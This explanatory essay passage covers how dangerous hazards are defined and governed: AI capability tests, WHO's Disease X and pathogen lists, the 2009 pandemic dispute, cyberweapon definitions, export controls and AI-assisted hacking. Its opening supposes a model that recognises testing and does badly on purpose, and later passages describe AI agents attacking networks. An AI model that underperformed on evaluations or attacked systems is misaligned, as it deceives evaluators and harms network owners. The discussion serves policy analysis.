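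Developers usually have a reason to want low rather than high scores on tests for dangerous abilities, because a score above a certain level can oblige them to add expensive safeguards. Volkswagen had a similar reason to want low emissions readings for its diesel cars. In 2015, US regulators revealed that the company had programmed the cars to recognise an official emissions test and reduce their pollution during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

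An AI developer can lower a model's score without trying to game the test, by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The ability remains, and someone who obtains the model may be able to train the refusals away. A model that can tell when it is being tested might also do badly on purpose. Evaluators can guard against some of this by keeping their questions secret, testing a version without refusals and changing the test regularly. But each change to the test makes new results harder to compare with old ones, unless evaluators run the old and new tests on the same models for a while.

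### What a test is enough for

A successful demonstration shows that a system has an ability under the conditions of the test. Once a model has broken into a set of computers, the only possible mistake is in interpreting the result, for example by overlooking a person's help or unrealistic defences.

A failed test supports a much weaker conclusion than a passed one. The model may lack the ability, or it may have refused, had poor instructions or needed more attempts. An evaluator can make the other explanations less likely one at a time, but cannot rule out explanations that nobody has thought of. A test score alone also cannot give the probability of a catastrophe, which depends as well on who can use the model, what they want and how well others can defend themselves.

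A test can serve as a legal boundary even if it measures the ability imperfectly, so long as everyone applies it the same way and someone has the authority to change it. Lawmakers leave room to change the test if they describe the ability in words and treat the current test as evidence of it. If they write that AGI *is* a score of 100 percent, they adopt Bridgman's original position. If a developer then trained a model to fail the test, nobody could accuse the developer of concealing AGI. After the Volkswagen scandal, regulators could call the cars too dirty even though they had passed the test, because the purpose of the law was clean air. Since 2017 the European Union has also required new car models to pass an emissions test on the road.

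## How do health agencies prepare for a pathogen nobody has identified?

Health agencies can study the likely relatives of an undiscovered pathogen, even though they cannot test for it, and they can build laboratories, trial networks and vaccine factories that would help against many different organisms. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates much of this research, and since 2018 its list of priority diseases has included an unidentified one that may not exist yet.

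### Disease X

When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, there was no licensed vaccine, and more than 11,000 people died. In 2015 WHO's member states asked for a faster way to get tests, vaccines and drugs to people in an emergency. The resulting programme, the R&D Blueprint, keeps a list of the diseases that most urgently need research.

WHO's *2018 Annual review of diseases prioritized under the Research and Development Blueprint* describes how a committee updated the list of priority diseases in February 2018. Its members scored 11 diseases on 29 factors, such as how easily each disease spreads between people. The final list had seven entries for known diseases, including Lassa fever and Zika, and an eighth for "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown disease. The committee could not score Disease X because an unidentified disease has no known death rate or animal host to compare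 with the others.

WHO explained the new entry in a statement that appears in Healio's *WHO prioritizes ‘Disease X’ in R&D blueprint* (2018), though the meeting report gives no reason for it. Disease X represents the knowledge that a pathogen not yet known to make people ill could cause a serious international epidemic. WHO wanted its research programme to be useful "as far as possible" against such a disease too.

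Disease X, WHO's placeholder for an unidentified pathogen, resembles Kaplan and Garrick's extra scenario for whatever nobody had thought of. But WHO has not given it a probability, and its *Prioritizing diseases for research and development in emergency contexts* warns that the list does not show the most likely causes of the next epidemic. In practice, the placeholder serves to justify spending on general preparation. A funder who followed a list of named diseases would have a reason to pay for a Lassa vaccine, but little reason to pay for a way of making vaccines quickly against any pathogen.

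The rest of the 2018 list became narrower because the committee preferred specific diseases to families of pathogens. For example, it replaced "filoviral diseases" with Ebola and Marburg. It put dangerous coronavirus diseases other than MERS and SARS on a watch list, and it stressed the risk from monkeypox but did not make it a priority. Within five years, a new coronavirus and monkeypox had both caused international emergencies.

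### Sorting 1,652 pathogens by family

In late 2022 WHO began a broader review based on virus families, which are groups of viruses that share an ancestor and usually have a similar structure. WHO's *Pathogens prioritization* (2024) describes how over 200 scientists from 54 countries assessed 1,652 pathogens in 28 virus families and one core group of bacteria.

A separate group of experts assessed each pathogen family, starting with a list of its members that can infect people and removing those with little or no epidemic potential. Each expert then independently answered a questionnaire about how each remaining pathogen spreads, how sick it makes people, and what vaccines and treatments exist. As in other Delphi studies, the experts could then revise their answers. A second questionnaire asked them to rate each pathogen's risk of causing an international emergency from 1 to 5, or to answer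 "insufficient data". The groups recommended a label for each pathogen, and in May 2024 a committee with members from every group compared the families and decided the final lists.

WHO gave the groups operational definitions so that they would use the labels in the same way.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priority pathogen | Its known spread, severity and treatments suggest that it could cause an international emergency | Nipah virus |
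| Prototype pathogen | It serves as a model for research that should also apply to its relatives | Vaccinia, a relative of smallpox |
| Pathogen X | It is not such a threat now, but plausible changes could make it one | Hendra virus |
| Cause for concern | Too little is known to classify it, but enough to worry experts | Menangle virus |

The meaning of the placeholder changed between 2018 and 2024. In 2018, "Disease X" meant a disease caused by a pathogen not known to make people ill. WHO's 2024 candidates for "Pathogen X" include West Nile virus, which has made people ill for decades, although the same report also uses the term for an unidentified pathogen. A list of candidates is useful for planning research, but it does not cover organisms that nobody has thought to suspect.

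Scientists choose a prototype mainly because studying it should help them understand its relatives. They may learn which of its proteins a vaccine should imitate, or which enzyme a drug could block, and then try the same approach on another member of the family. They also consider how easy the prototype is to work with. Vaccinia is a useful prototype for smallpox, which is almost impossible to study outside a few special laboratories, because it needs much less containment and immunity to it also protects against smallpox. The committee chose four prototypes for the flaviviruses, the family that includes dengue, because different mosquitoes and ticks carry these viruses. It chose none for bacteria because it considered each priority species too distinctive to represent the others.

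The committee rated 11 virus families as high risk and 14 as low, but named prototypes for 10 of the low-risk families too. WHO justified this by comparing a focus on known threats to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Researchers know most about pathogens that have already caused outbreaks, and many regions rich in wildlife have little surveillance. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI, 2024), which funds vaccine development, joined WHO in calling for research on whole families regardless of their apparent risk. WHO is setting up an international research consortium for each family.

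Oropouche virus shows why a low risk rating is a poor reason to stop studying a virus family. The committee rated its family low risk and described the virus as normally not fatal. *Updated WHO list of emerging pathogens for a potential future pandemic* (Ukoaka, Okesanya and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 8,000 cases in the Americas that year and the first two known deaths. The rating may still have been right, since the outbreak was far from a pandemic, but the experts had not expected the deaths.

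Even for known pathogens, it is hard to check WHO's choices against those of other agencies. Pulik, Sadler and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the prioritisation of high-consequence infectious pathogens for research preparedness*, compared 13 prioritisation exercises and could not combine them into a meaningful ranking, partly because some agencies listed species and others listed whole groups.

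### How much did this help against COVID-19?

The virus that causes COVID-19 fitted the 2018 description of Disease X because nobody knew of it before the outbreak. But it was closely related to the SARS virus, which was listed separately, so scientists knew a good deal about it as soon as they saw its genome.

The most valuable earlier work concerned the spike, the protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells. The spike changes shape during entry, and a vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the shape the spike has beforehand. Scientists studying MERS had found they could hold the spike in that shape by replacing two of its building blocks with proline, a stiffer one. In 2020 Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used the same two replacements in their COVID-19 vaccines. The idea of holding a viral protein in its earlier shape had come from research on RSV, a common respiratory virus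 in another family. Oxford University's team also reused a method from MERS research, in which a harmless chimpanzee virus delivers the gene for the spike.

Chinese scientists published the genome of SARS-CoV-2 on 11 January 2020. Moderna's first volunteer received a dose 65 days later, on 16 March, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the genome was published. The mumps vaccine, often cited as the fastest before that, had taken about four years. Earlier research on the coronavirus family only partly explains this speed. Governments also paid for factories before they knew which vaccines would work, and infections were so common that large trials produced results within months.

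The Disease X placeholder probably deserves little credit, because it had been on the list for less than two years when the outbreak began, and the crucial work on MERS was older. The named entries for SARS and MERS had not led to a finished product either. In Scientific American's *These Pathogens Could Spark the Next Pandemic, Scientists Warn*, the virologist Malik Peiris said that no human vaccine was available for any coronavirus before COVID-19, even though SARS had appeared 17 years earlier.

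Preparation for Disease X did not stop COVID-19 from spreading or give hospitals enough tests and masks. WHO estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than normal. By the end of 2021, most people in rich countries had received a vaccine, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

Preparation can also fail when the pathogen is known, as it did with monkeypox virus, which causes mpox. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, 2026) argues that decades of neglect allowed the virus to become a global threat. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that it had circulated for more than 50 years, mostly in poor African communities. After WHO declared an emergency in 2022, wealthy countries got vaccines while the Democratic Republic of Congo, at the centre of the epidemic,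 had none. WHO declared a second emergency in 2024. Neither a placeholder nor a better definition would have solved this problem, because scientists had long been able to identify the virus.

### The 100 Days Mission

A vaccine that arrives after 326 days is too late for many people. In 2021 Britain used its G7 presidency to promote the *100 Days Mission*, which aims to have a safe and effective vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. CEPI leads the work on vaccines. In 2024 Gregory Barnsley and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that meeting this target for COVID-19 would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths.

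The plan depends on doing most of the work before anyone identifies the new pathogen. Scientists would already have made and tested a vaccine against a related virus, so they would need to change only the part that targets the virus. Regulators would already know the underlying technology. Trial sites would have agreed on procedures, and factories would have reserved capacity.

An outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease, tested these arrangements in the DRC in 2026. Scientists had known of the virus since 2007, but it had no licensed vaccine. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) describes the response from CEPI's perspective. WHO declared an international emergency 12 days after receiving the first reports, compared with 138 days in the West African epidemic. CEPI signed its first vaccine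 contracts within two weeks, and researchers gave the first trial doses 80 days after the first reported case.

That was much faster than in 2014, but no faster than for COVID-19, when Moderna gave its first trial dose 76 days after the first public report of the outbreak in Wuhan. A first dose is also only a start, because early trials check safety and immune responses in small groups. By 13 September, more than four months after the first reports, there were over 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths but no licensed vaccine, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). The response had missed the 100-day target, although CEPI was by then supporting five candidates.

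Having doses ready before an outbreak matters far more than working quickly once it starts. When Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola virus, broke out in Uganda in 2022, candidate vaccines took 79 days to arrive, and by then there were no patients left. When it returned in 2025, doses were already in the country and a trial began within four days.

Even a vaccine that met the target would arrive after the pathogen had spread widely. If cases doubled every ten days, they would increase 1,024-fold in 100 days. Finding the outbreak ten days sooner would halve the number of cases on the day the vaccine was ready. Delivering the vaccine would also be difficult where there are few freezers. CEPI's *India ramps up Disease X preparedness with $8.9 million funding boost* (2026) announced support for an RNA vaccine technology that does not need freezers.

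### The 2009 dispute over "pandemic"

Planners for Disease X can prepare without knowing which organism they will face, but at some point an official has to decide whether an outbreak counts as a pandemic. Much can depend on that label, as it did in 2009 with a new H1N1 influenza virus known as swine flu.

In 2009, WHO's guidance had six phases, which tracked where a virus was spreading. Phase 5 required sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one of WHO's regions. Phase 6, a pandemic, also required outbreaks in a country in another region. The phases did not depend on how ill the virus made people. WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June, when 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 cases, and described the pandemic as moderate.

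WHO's declaration of a pandemic committed several European governments to buying vaccines under contracts they had already signed. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than one in ten of its people. Critics suspected that drug companies had influenced the declaration, and journalists found that some of WHO's influenza advisers had received money from manufacturers.

Until early May 2009, a page on WHO's website described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO removed the phrase after a journalist asked how it applied to swine flu. To critics, WHO appeared to have loosened its definition of a pandemic just before declaring one.

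In the *BMJ* that year, Peter Doshi, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued more broadly that officials had planned for a catastrophe like the 1918 influenza and then applied those plans to a virus that was mild for most people. He proposed classifying outbreaks by severity as well as spread, so that a widespread mild disease would call for a different response from a rare deadly one. In "The elusive definition of pandemic influenza" (2011), he added that WHO had never formally defined pandemic influenza. It had defined phases and published descriptions, and the public had reasonably taken the descriptions seriously.

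WHO replied that its formal guidance had never made severity a condition, that the web page had been wrong, and that it had drafted the new guidance before the virus appeared. The epidemiologist Heath Kelly answered Doshi in "The classical definition of a pandemic is not elusive" (2011). He pointed out that epidemiologists have long used the word for an epidemic that crosses borders and affects many people, however ill it makes them. Pandemic influenza is distinct because it spreads nearly simultaneously around the world, including outside the usual influenza season, as the 2009 virus did.

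Leaving severity out is also practical, because nobody can measure it well in the first weeks. If doctors know of 1,000 cases and 20 deaths, the death rate appears to be 2 percent. But if another 99,000 people had a mild illness and never saw a doctor, the true rate is 0.02 percent. Governments had to order vaccines while the death rate was still uncertain, because production takes months.

Later estimates did not settle how severe the pandemic had been. A study led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that between about 150,000 and 575,000 people died in the first year, a range similar to that for seasonal influenza. But about 80 percent of those who died were under 65, whereas seasonal influenza mostly kills older people, so the pandemic took many more years of life than seasonal influenza would with the same number of deaths.

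WHO's director-general asked a committee of outside experts, chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, to review the response. In 2011 it reported no evidence of malfeasance and no direct evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. It also criticised WHO for needlessly complicated phases, for having no consistent measure of severity, and for weak procedures for disclosing conflicts of interest. WHO's poor explanation of the change to its website had increased suspicion. The committee concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

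Kelly defined "pandemic" correctly, but the word was a bad trigger for a standard response, as Doshi argued. Officials can quickly apply a definition based on spread by counting affected countries, but a government cannot work out from that count how much vaccine to buy. WHO could have kept the definition if governments had tied their vaccine contracts to something else. In 2013 it reduced its six pandemic phases to four, began to treat severity separately, and told countries to act on their own risk assessments.

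### Who declares a pandemic emergency?

WHO still had no agreed definition of "pandemic" when it planned its review of pathogen families in 2022. It called the term "difficult to define" and used "public health emergency of international concern" instead. That category comes from the International Health Regulations, the treaty under which countries report outbreaks to one another. A country must notify WHO of any event that meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread internationally, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

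Countries agreed in 2024 to add a higher level of alarm, the *pandemic emergency*, and the amended regulations took effect on 19 September 2025. The United States rejected the amendments. An event must first be an international emergency caused by a communicable disease, and it must then meet four more conditions:

1. The disease has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
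2. It has exceeded the capacity of those countries' health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It has caused substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid, fair and closely coordinated international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The definition includes severity indirectly, through the effect on hospitals and society. The 2009 influenza virus clearly met the first condition, but it did not overwhelm most countries' health systems. In June of that year, officials could still have argued that there was a high risk it would. The phrase "high risk" lets WHO act before the damage is done, but the regulations do not attach a probability to it, so two careful people could disagree about whether the same outbreak meets the definition.

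The regulations deal with such disagreements by giving the final decision to WHO's director-general, who first hears from the affected country and an emergency committee of experts but does not have to follow their advice. In July 2022, nine members of the mpox committee opposed declaring an international emergency and six supported it. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway. A decision-maker whose authority countries accept can therefore make up for some vagueness in a definition.

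The new label may also determine who gets medical supplies. The Pandemic Agreement that countries adopted in May 2025 aims to give WHO access to 20 percent of participating manufacturers' production of vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic emergency. If that system takes effect, money will again depend on the definition, and companies and governments will have reason to argue over borderline cases.

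### Can a virus's relatives mislead?

Preparation for unknown pathogens works as well as it does because new pathogens usually resemble known ones. SARS, MERS, Zika and COVID-19 all came from known virus families. Members of a family often share the mechanisms that vaccines and drugs act on, and past outbreaks give planners a rough idea of how a new one could unfold. Many of the resources are also useful in ordinary years. Laboratories that track seasonal influenza can look for a new strain, and in 2020 dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that most hospitals already had, turned out to save the lives of some patients with severe COVID-19. People planning for AGI have no comparable set of past cases.

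But a new pathogen can differ from its known relatives in the feature that matters for containing it. People with SARS were most infectious when they were clearly ill, so health workers could stop the disease in 2003 by isolating patients. Because of this experience, many officials expected the virus that causes COVID-19 to behave similarly and concentrated on people with symptoms, but a large share of infections came from people who had no symptoms yet.

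Bundibugyo virus exposed a similar problem with prototypes. WHO had chosen Zaire virus, which caused the West African epidemic and for which there is a licensed vaccine, as the prototype for its family. WHO's 2024 list also included Sudan and Marburg viruses, with a note that there is no cross-protection among the three. Bundibugyo was neither a priority nor one of the published candidates for Pathogen X. The less specific 2018 entry for "Ebola viral disease" would arguably have covered it.

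WHO replies to this objection that a prototype gives researchers a head start rather than a finished vaccine. It names several prototypes for diverse pathogen families and recommends studying even the members that seem harmless. The Bundibugyo response offers some support for this approach. CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026) describes a candidate based on a weakened form of vaccinia. A similar technology is used in a licensed vaccine for smallpox and mpox, and in a Zaire virus vaccine that has produced lasting immunity. Researchers could begin with a delivery method they already understood, even though the Zaire vaccine might not protect against Bundibugyo.

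The reply is convincing for vaccines, because a trial can show that an assumption drawn from a related virus was wrong before millions of people receive a dose. It is weaker for quarantine rules and hospital plans, because officials have to adopt these within days and may not learn that the new virus spreads differently until it has already infected people.

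## How are cyberweapons controlled and defended against without an agreed definition?

Unlike with a new virus, people can still dispute whether a piece of software is a cyberweapon after experts have examined it. The US Department of Defense told Congress in 2011 that there was no international consensus on the meaning of "cyber weapon", and governments have not reached one since. They have still restricted exports of hacking tools, companies have defended their networks, and insurers have sold policies against attacks. Exporters and insurers have spent years disputing wording, but defenders have mostly managed without a definition.

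### Why examining the code is not enough

In *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar of cyber policy, divides a cyberweapon into two parts. The penetration mechanism gets into a computer, usually through a flaw in its software, and the payload is the program that then runs there. An analyst can understand both parts perfectly and still not know whether their use is harmful. Police with legal authority might use a program to disable the encryption on a criminal's computer, and a criminal might use the same program against a government. Lin thinks the most important legitimate use of such tools may be testing one's own defences.

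The French programmer Benjamin Delpy wrote Mimikatz to show that Windows kept passwords in memory, where an intruder could read them. Companies began paying testers to try it on their networks. In 2017 Russian military hackers built the same technique into NotPetya, a program that wiped computers around the world.

The harm also depends on the target. Stuxnet spread to more than 100,000 Windows computers without damaging them, but it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. In The Register's *The cyber-weapons paradox* (2012), Thomas Rid of King's College London pointed out that code carries no explosive charge, so any physical damage has to come from the machine under attack. He concluded that the most powerful cyberweapons would do little collateral damage, because their makers would have to tailor them to one target. NotPetya, a strong counterexample, did about $10 billion of damage,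 by the White House's estimate, because so many companies ran the same software. Testing a program in a laboratory is therefore not enough to work out how much harm it could do without also knowing which computers it might reach.

A company that finds an intruder in its network usually cannot tell whether to expect spying or sabotage, because only the payload separates the two and the intruder may be able to replace it remotely. The difference matters in law. In *Easier Said than Done*, Brown and Metcalf (2014) describe a "gentleman's agreement" among nations to ignore espionage in international law, and say that deciding which operations count as espionage is a real challenge.

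Governments also disagree about whether information itself can be a weapon. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, found only one treaty definition in this area, from the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, whose members include Russia and China. Their 2009 agreement defines "information war" broadly enough to cover efforts to destabilise a society through mass psychological manipulation. A foreign news site could fit that description. Western governments have resisted such language because it could justify censorship, and prefer to talk about attacks on computers and networks.

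### Design, aim or effect

One way to define a cyberweapon is by its design. Route Fifty's *Cyber weapons* (2015) proposed four characteristics that analysts had found by taking recent malicious programs apart. An investigator can look for these in the code, whereas the attacker's intention may be unknowable. But a design test is hard to apply to Mimikatz, which Delpy wrote as a demonstration. It can also miss attacks that need little special code at the decisive moment. In 2015, intruders cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine by taking remote control of the power companies' own systems.

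*Cyber-Weapons* (Rid and McBurney, 2012) instead defines a cyberweapon by its aim. The definition, which the National Security Archive reproduces, covers code that someone uses, or designs for use, to threaten or cause physical, functional or mental harm to structures, systems or living beings. Mimikatz can therefore be a weapon or a test, depending on the user's aim. The definition leaves out a program that only copies files. It can also leave out a serious hazard if nobody meant any harm, as with the Morris worm of 1988. A programming error made the worm copy itself far more often than its author had intended, which crashed about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time.

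The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, defines cyberweapons mainly by their effects. Under its test, software is a cyberweapon if it is used, designed or intended to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. The experts counted a loss of function as damage if the system needed repair, but they could not agree about milder disruption. Lawyers can apply this test fairly well after an attack, but less easily beforehand, because the effects may not be known until the payload runs.

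Michael Schmitt, who edited the manual, later argued with Biller in *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations as Weapons, Means, or Methods* (2019) that code is never a weapon. They surveyed accepted weapons from clubs to nerve agents and found that each harms its target directly. Code, they said, only gives instructions, which the target machine then carries out. They compared this to an air traffic controller who causes a crash by lying to a pilot about the plane's altitude. The controller is responsible for the crash, but nobody would call the message a weapon.

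Their comparison with biological weapons is less convincing. They say that a virus, unlike code, damages the body without the body having to act on anything. But a virus reproduces by getting a cell to read its genes and build copies, which is much closer to a computer following malicious instructions than they allow. Their conclusion also addresses only which rules of war apply, such as the duty to review new weapons for legality and the ban on moving munitions across neutral countries, and a program that is not a weapon in this legal sense could still black out a city.

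The four definitions give different verdicts on ordinary examples.

| Example | Lin: built to impair or spy on a computer | Rid and McBurney: aim of harm | *Tallinn Manual*: injury or damage | Biller and Schmitt: direct harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A program that secretly copies aircraft designs | Yes | No | No | No |
| A flood of traffic that takes a bank's website offline for an afternoon | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
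| A password-stealing tool in the hands of a hired tester | Yes | No | No | No |

Lin would count all four as cyberweapons, while Biller and Schmitt would count none. Some armed forces avoid the problem by using a different term. Biller and Schmitt note that the US Air Force and the British Ministry of Defence now prefer "cyber capabilities".

### The Wassenaar controls on "intrusion software"

Governments tried to write a workable definition in 2013 through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of then 41 countries that agree on lists of military and dual-use goods and control their export under national law. They wanted to stop companies such as FinFisher and Hacking Team from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. Their new category, "intrusion software", covered software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. The software also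 had to either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal path so that it would run instructions from outside.

The members controlled the systems for generating, operating and delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself, so that researchers could keep exchanging samples of malicious code. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, objected that this still covered the basic tools of computer security. Changing a program's normal execution path, for example, is a common technique. Microsoft's Detours library uses it to repair and monitor software, and BlackICE, an early personal firewall, used it to install itself in Windows. The control text exempted debuggers and a few other kinds of tool, but security products combine many techniques, so a short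 list of exceptions could not cover them.

Bratus and colleagues thought the drafters had confused a technique with one of its uses. They proposed controlling "exfiltration software", which sends out data without the informed permission of the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. Their definition is much closer to what dissidents fear, but it would not cover a program that only destroys machines. It would also let a government that runs a university's network give permission as its administrator and then spy on the students.

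The dispute became urgent in the United States in 2015, when the Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the 2013 text. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) describes a vocal protest from the technology industry. Four members of Congress pointed out that researchers often report flaws to an anonymous email address a company has set up for the purpose. Researchers cannot know who will read the message, so they might unknowingly export controlled technology to a foreign employee. Just Security doubted that regulators could easily write rules that caught FinFisher's products but not automatic software updaters.

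The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal. According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, the United States then said it would try to have the controls removed. Any change needed the agreement of all 41 members, and in December 2016 they accepted only minor rewording. SecurityWeek attributed the failure partly to Europeans being mainly concerned about politics and Americans about trade.

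The members went further in December 2017. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) reported that they exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", and defined both terms. Dechert's *Export Controls* (2017) describes another exemption for software that delivers updates only if the system's owner or administrator authorises them, provided that the update is not itself intrusion software. These changes kept the 2013 definition of intrusion software, but whether people needed a licence now depended partly on what they were doing with the technology.

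Later rules relied even more on the intended use of an item. The United States implemented the controls in March 2022, with a broad exception for cybersecurity exports. Exporters cannot use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with a computer or its data without the owner's authorisation. Since 2021 the European Union has been able to require a licence for surveillance technology not on its control list if an authority warns the exporter that the buyer may use it for repression or serious human rights abuses.

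It is unclear how much the controls have achieved. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling surveillance software to Turkey without the required licence, so the law could at least be used against one of the companies it was written for. But a licence requirement does little if the government is willing to grant the licence. The Israeli company NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware abroad with its government's approval, and some buyers used it against journalists and activists. In 2021 the United States restricted exports to NSO by name, which did not require defining a cyberweapon.

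### Banning a weapon by its purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 avoid a similar problem with the *general-purpose criterion*, which covers an item because of its purpose, whether or not it appears on a list. The biological treaty prohibits germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The chemical treaty counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose.

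Chlorine shows why this is useful. Cities disinfect drinking water with it, so a treaty could hardly ban it, and the chemical treaty does not list it. International investigators found that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine on towns, which was still as illegal as using a nerve agent. The treaty's lists, called schedules, are for identifying the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors must check.

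The Novichok nerve agents tested the arrangement. Soviet chemists had developed them in secret from the 1970s, and one of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in 1992. The agents were still not on the schedules in March 2018, when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman who came into contact with the poison months later, died. The attack violated the treaty as it stood, because no permitted purpose could explain it. In November 2019 the members agreed to add Novichok agents to the schedules, which they had never extended before. The change took effect in June 2020 and made the agents subject to the rules on declaration and inspection.

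A treaty could prohibit hostile software in the same way, and criminal law already has a precedent. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, opened for signature in 2001, requires its members to outlaw making or selling tools designed mainly for computer crime if the maker or seller intends them to be used for such a crime. It excludes authorised testing. Prosecutors can often prove intent afterwards from messages, payments and the choice of victim.

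Inspectors trying to prevent an attack have a much harder job with software than with chemicals, because they can't use quantity as evidence. The chemical treaty allows each country to hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous scheduled chemicals for research, medicine and protection, so a warehouse with 100 tonnes of nerve agent has no innocent explanation. A tester and an army planning to attack a million computers each need only one working copy of an attack program. A chemical plant also needs special equipment and produces waste that can be sampled, while a programmer can keep the code on a laptop and delete it before inspectors arrive.

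Governments also agree less about cyberweapons than about biological weapons. Lin contrasts the two: almost everyone regards the use of biological weapons as wrong, whereas most countries spy on others through computers and consider their own spying justified. Even where governments agree, a ban by purpose can be hard to enforce. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty, which has no inspectors, and then ran a vast secret weapons programme for nearly two decades. A general-purpose criterion makes a ban cover newly invented weapons, but it doesn't help anyone detect them.

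### Defending against an attack nobody has named

A company can protect itself without deciding whether an intruder is a spy, a thief or a soldier. It can install *patches*, updates that correct known flaws. It can *segment* its network, dividing it so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. It can keep backups where an intruder cannot alter them, and rehearse operating with its computers down.

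The attackers behind NotPetya hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used to file their taxes. It then spread between computers partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about 15 weeks earlier, in March 2017. Patching alone was not enough, because NotPetya could also use stolen passwords to enter patched computers. Strict network segmentation would have slowed its spread by either route.

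The shipping company Maersk lost nearly all of its network within hours. It had about 150 copies of the servers that record who may use which computer, and each was meant to back up the others. Nobody had planned for losing them all at once. Maersk recovered the data from a single server in Ghana that had survived because a power cut had disconnected it. The company then rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. Its planners needed to question their assumption that the servers would fail one at a time, which they could have done without knowing the name of the attack.

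Naming attacks has become less useful to defenders in another way. Antivirus companies traditionally recognised a malicious program by comparing it with known "families". Analysts told Johnson (2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*) that attackers increasingly build new software for each victim, which makes families harder to track. A defence that looks for suspicious behaviour, such as one computer suddenly trying to log in to hundreds of others, does not depend on having seen the program before.

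In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using frameworks, originally built to test defences, that let AI agents find and exploit weaknesses with little supervision. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC named six of these frameworks but added that "different tools come and go". None of the weaknesses were new, and the NCSC concluded that good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

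That strongly supports defending against weaknesses rather than particular weapons, but it covers only the attacks the agency had seen. Current frameworks are easy to detect because they try many things in quick succession. The NCSC warned that future ones might be stealthier, in which case some intrusions would go unreported because the victims hadn't noticed them.

### Would good practice stop a new kind of attack?

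A week later, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* in response to a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, designed with the NCSC, that had many of the recommended defences. Its engineers did not plant a flaw for the models to find. With its safeguards against hacking switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke through the network's defences in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

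Twelve successes out of 12 are good evidence that the newest model can reliably defeat this network. If its true success rate were below 78 percent, a perfect record would occur less than 5 percent of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But every attempt was on the same network, so the record does not show how many other well-defended networks the model could enter. Zero Energy also had no staff watching for intruders, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The NCSC cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The agency thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British business networks, especially those without basic protections.

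Zero Energy mainly tested whether good practice keeps an attacker out. It did not test whether a company could detect an intruder, isolate the affected computers and restore its data. The NCSC's advice after the test covered all three, as well as disconnecting whatever does not need the internet and patching the rest within hours. The Record reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer had also told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates for flaws that AI would uncover. Much like WHO's planning for Disease X, this advice is meant to prepare for a hazard that nobody can yet describe in detail.

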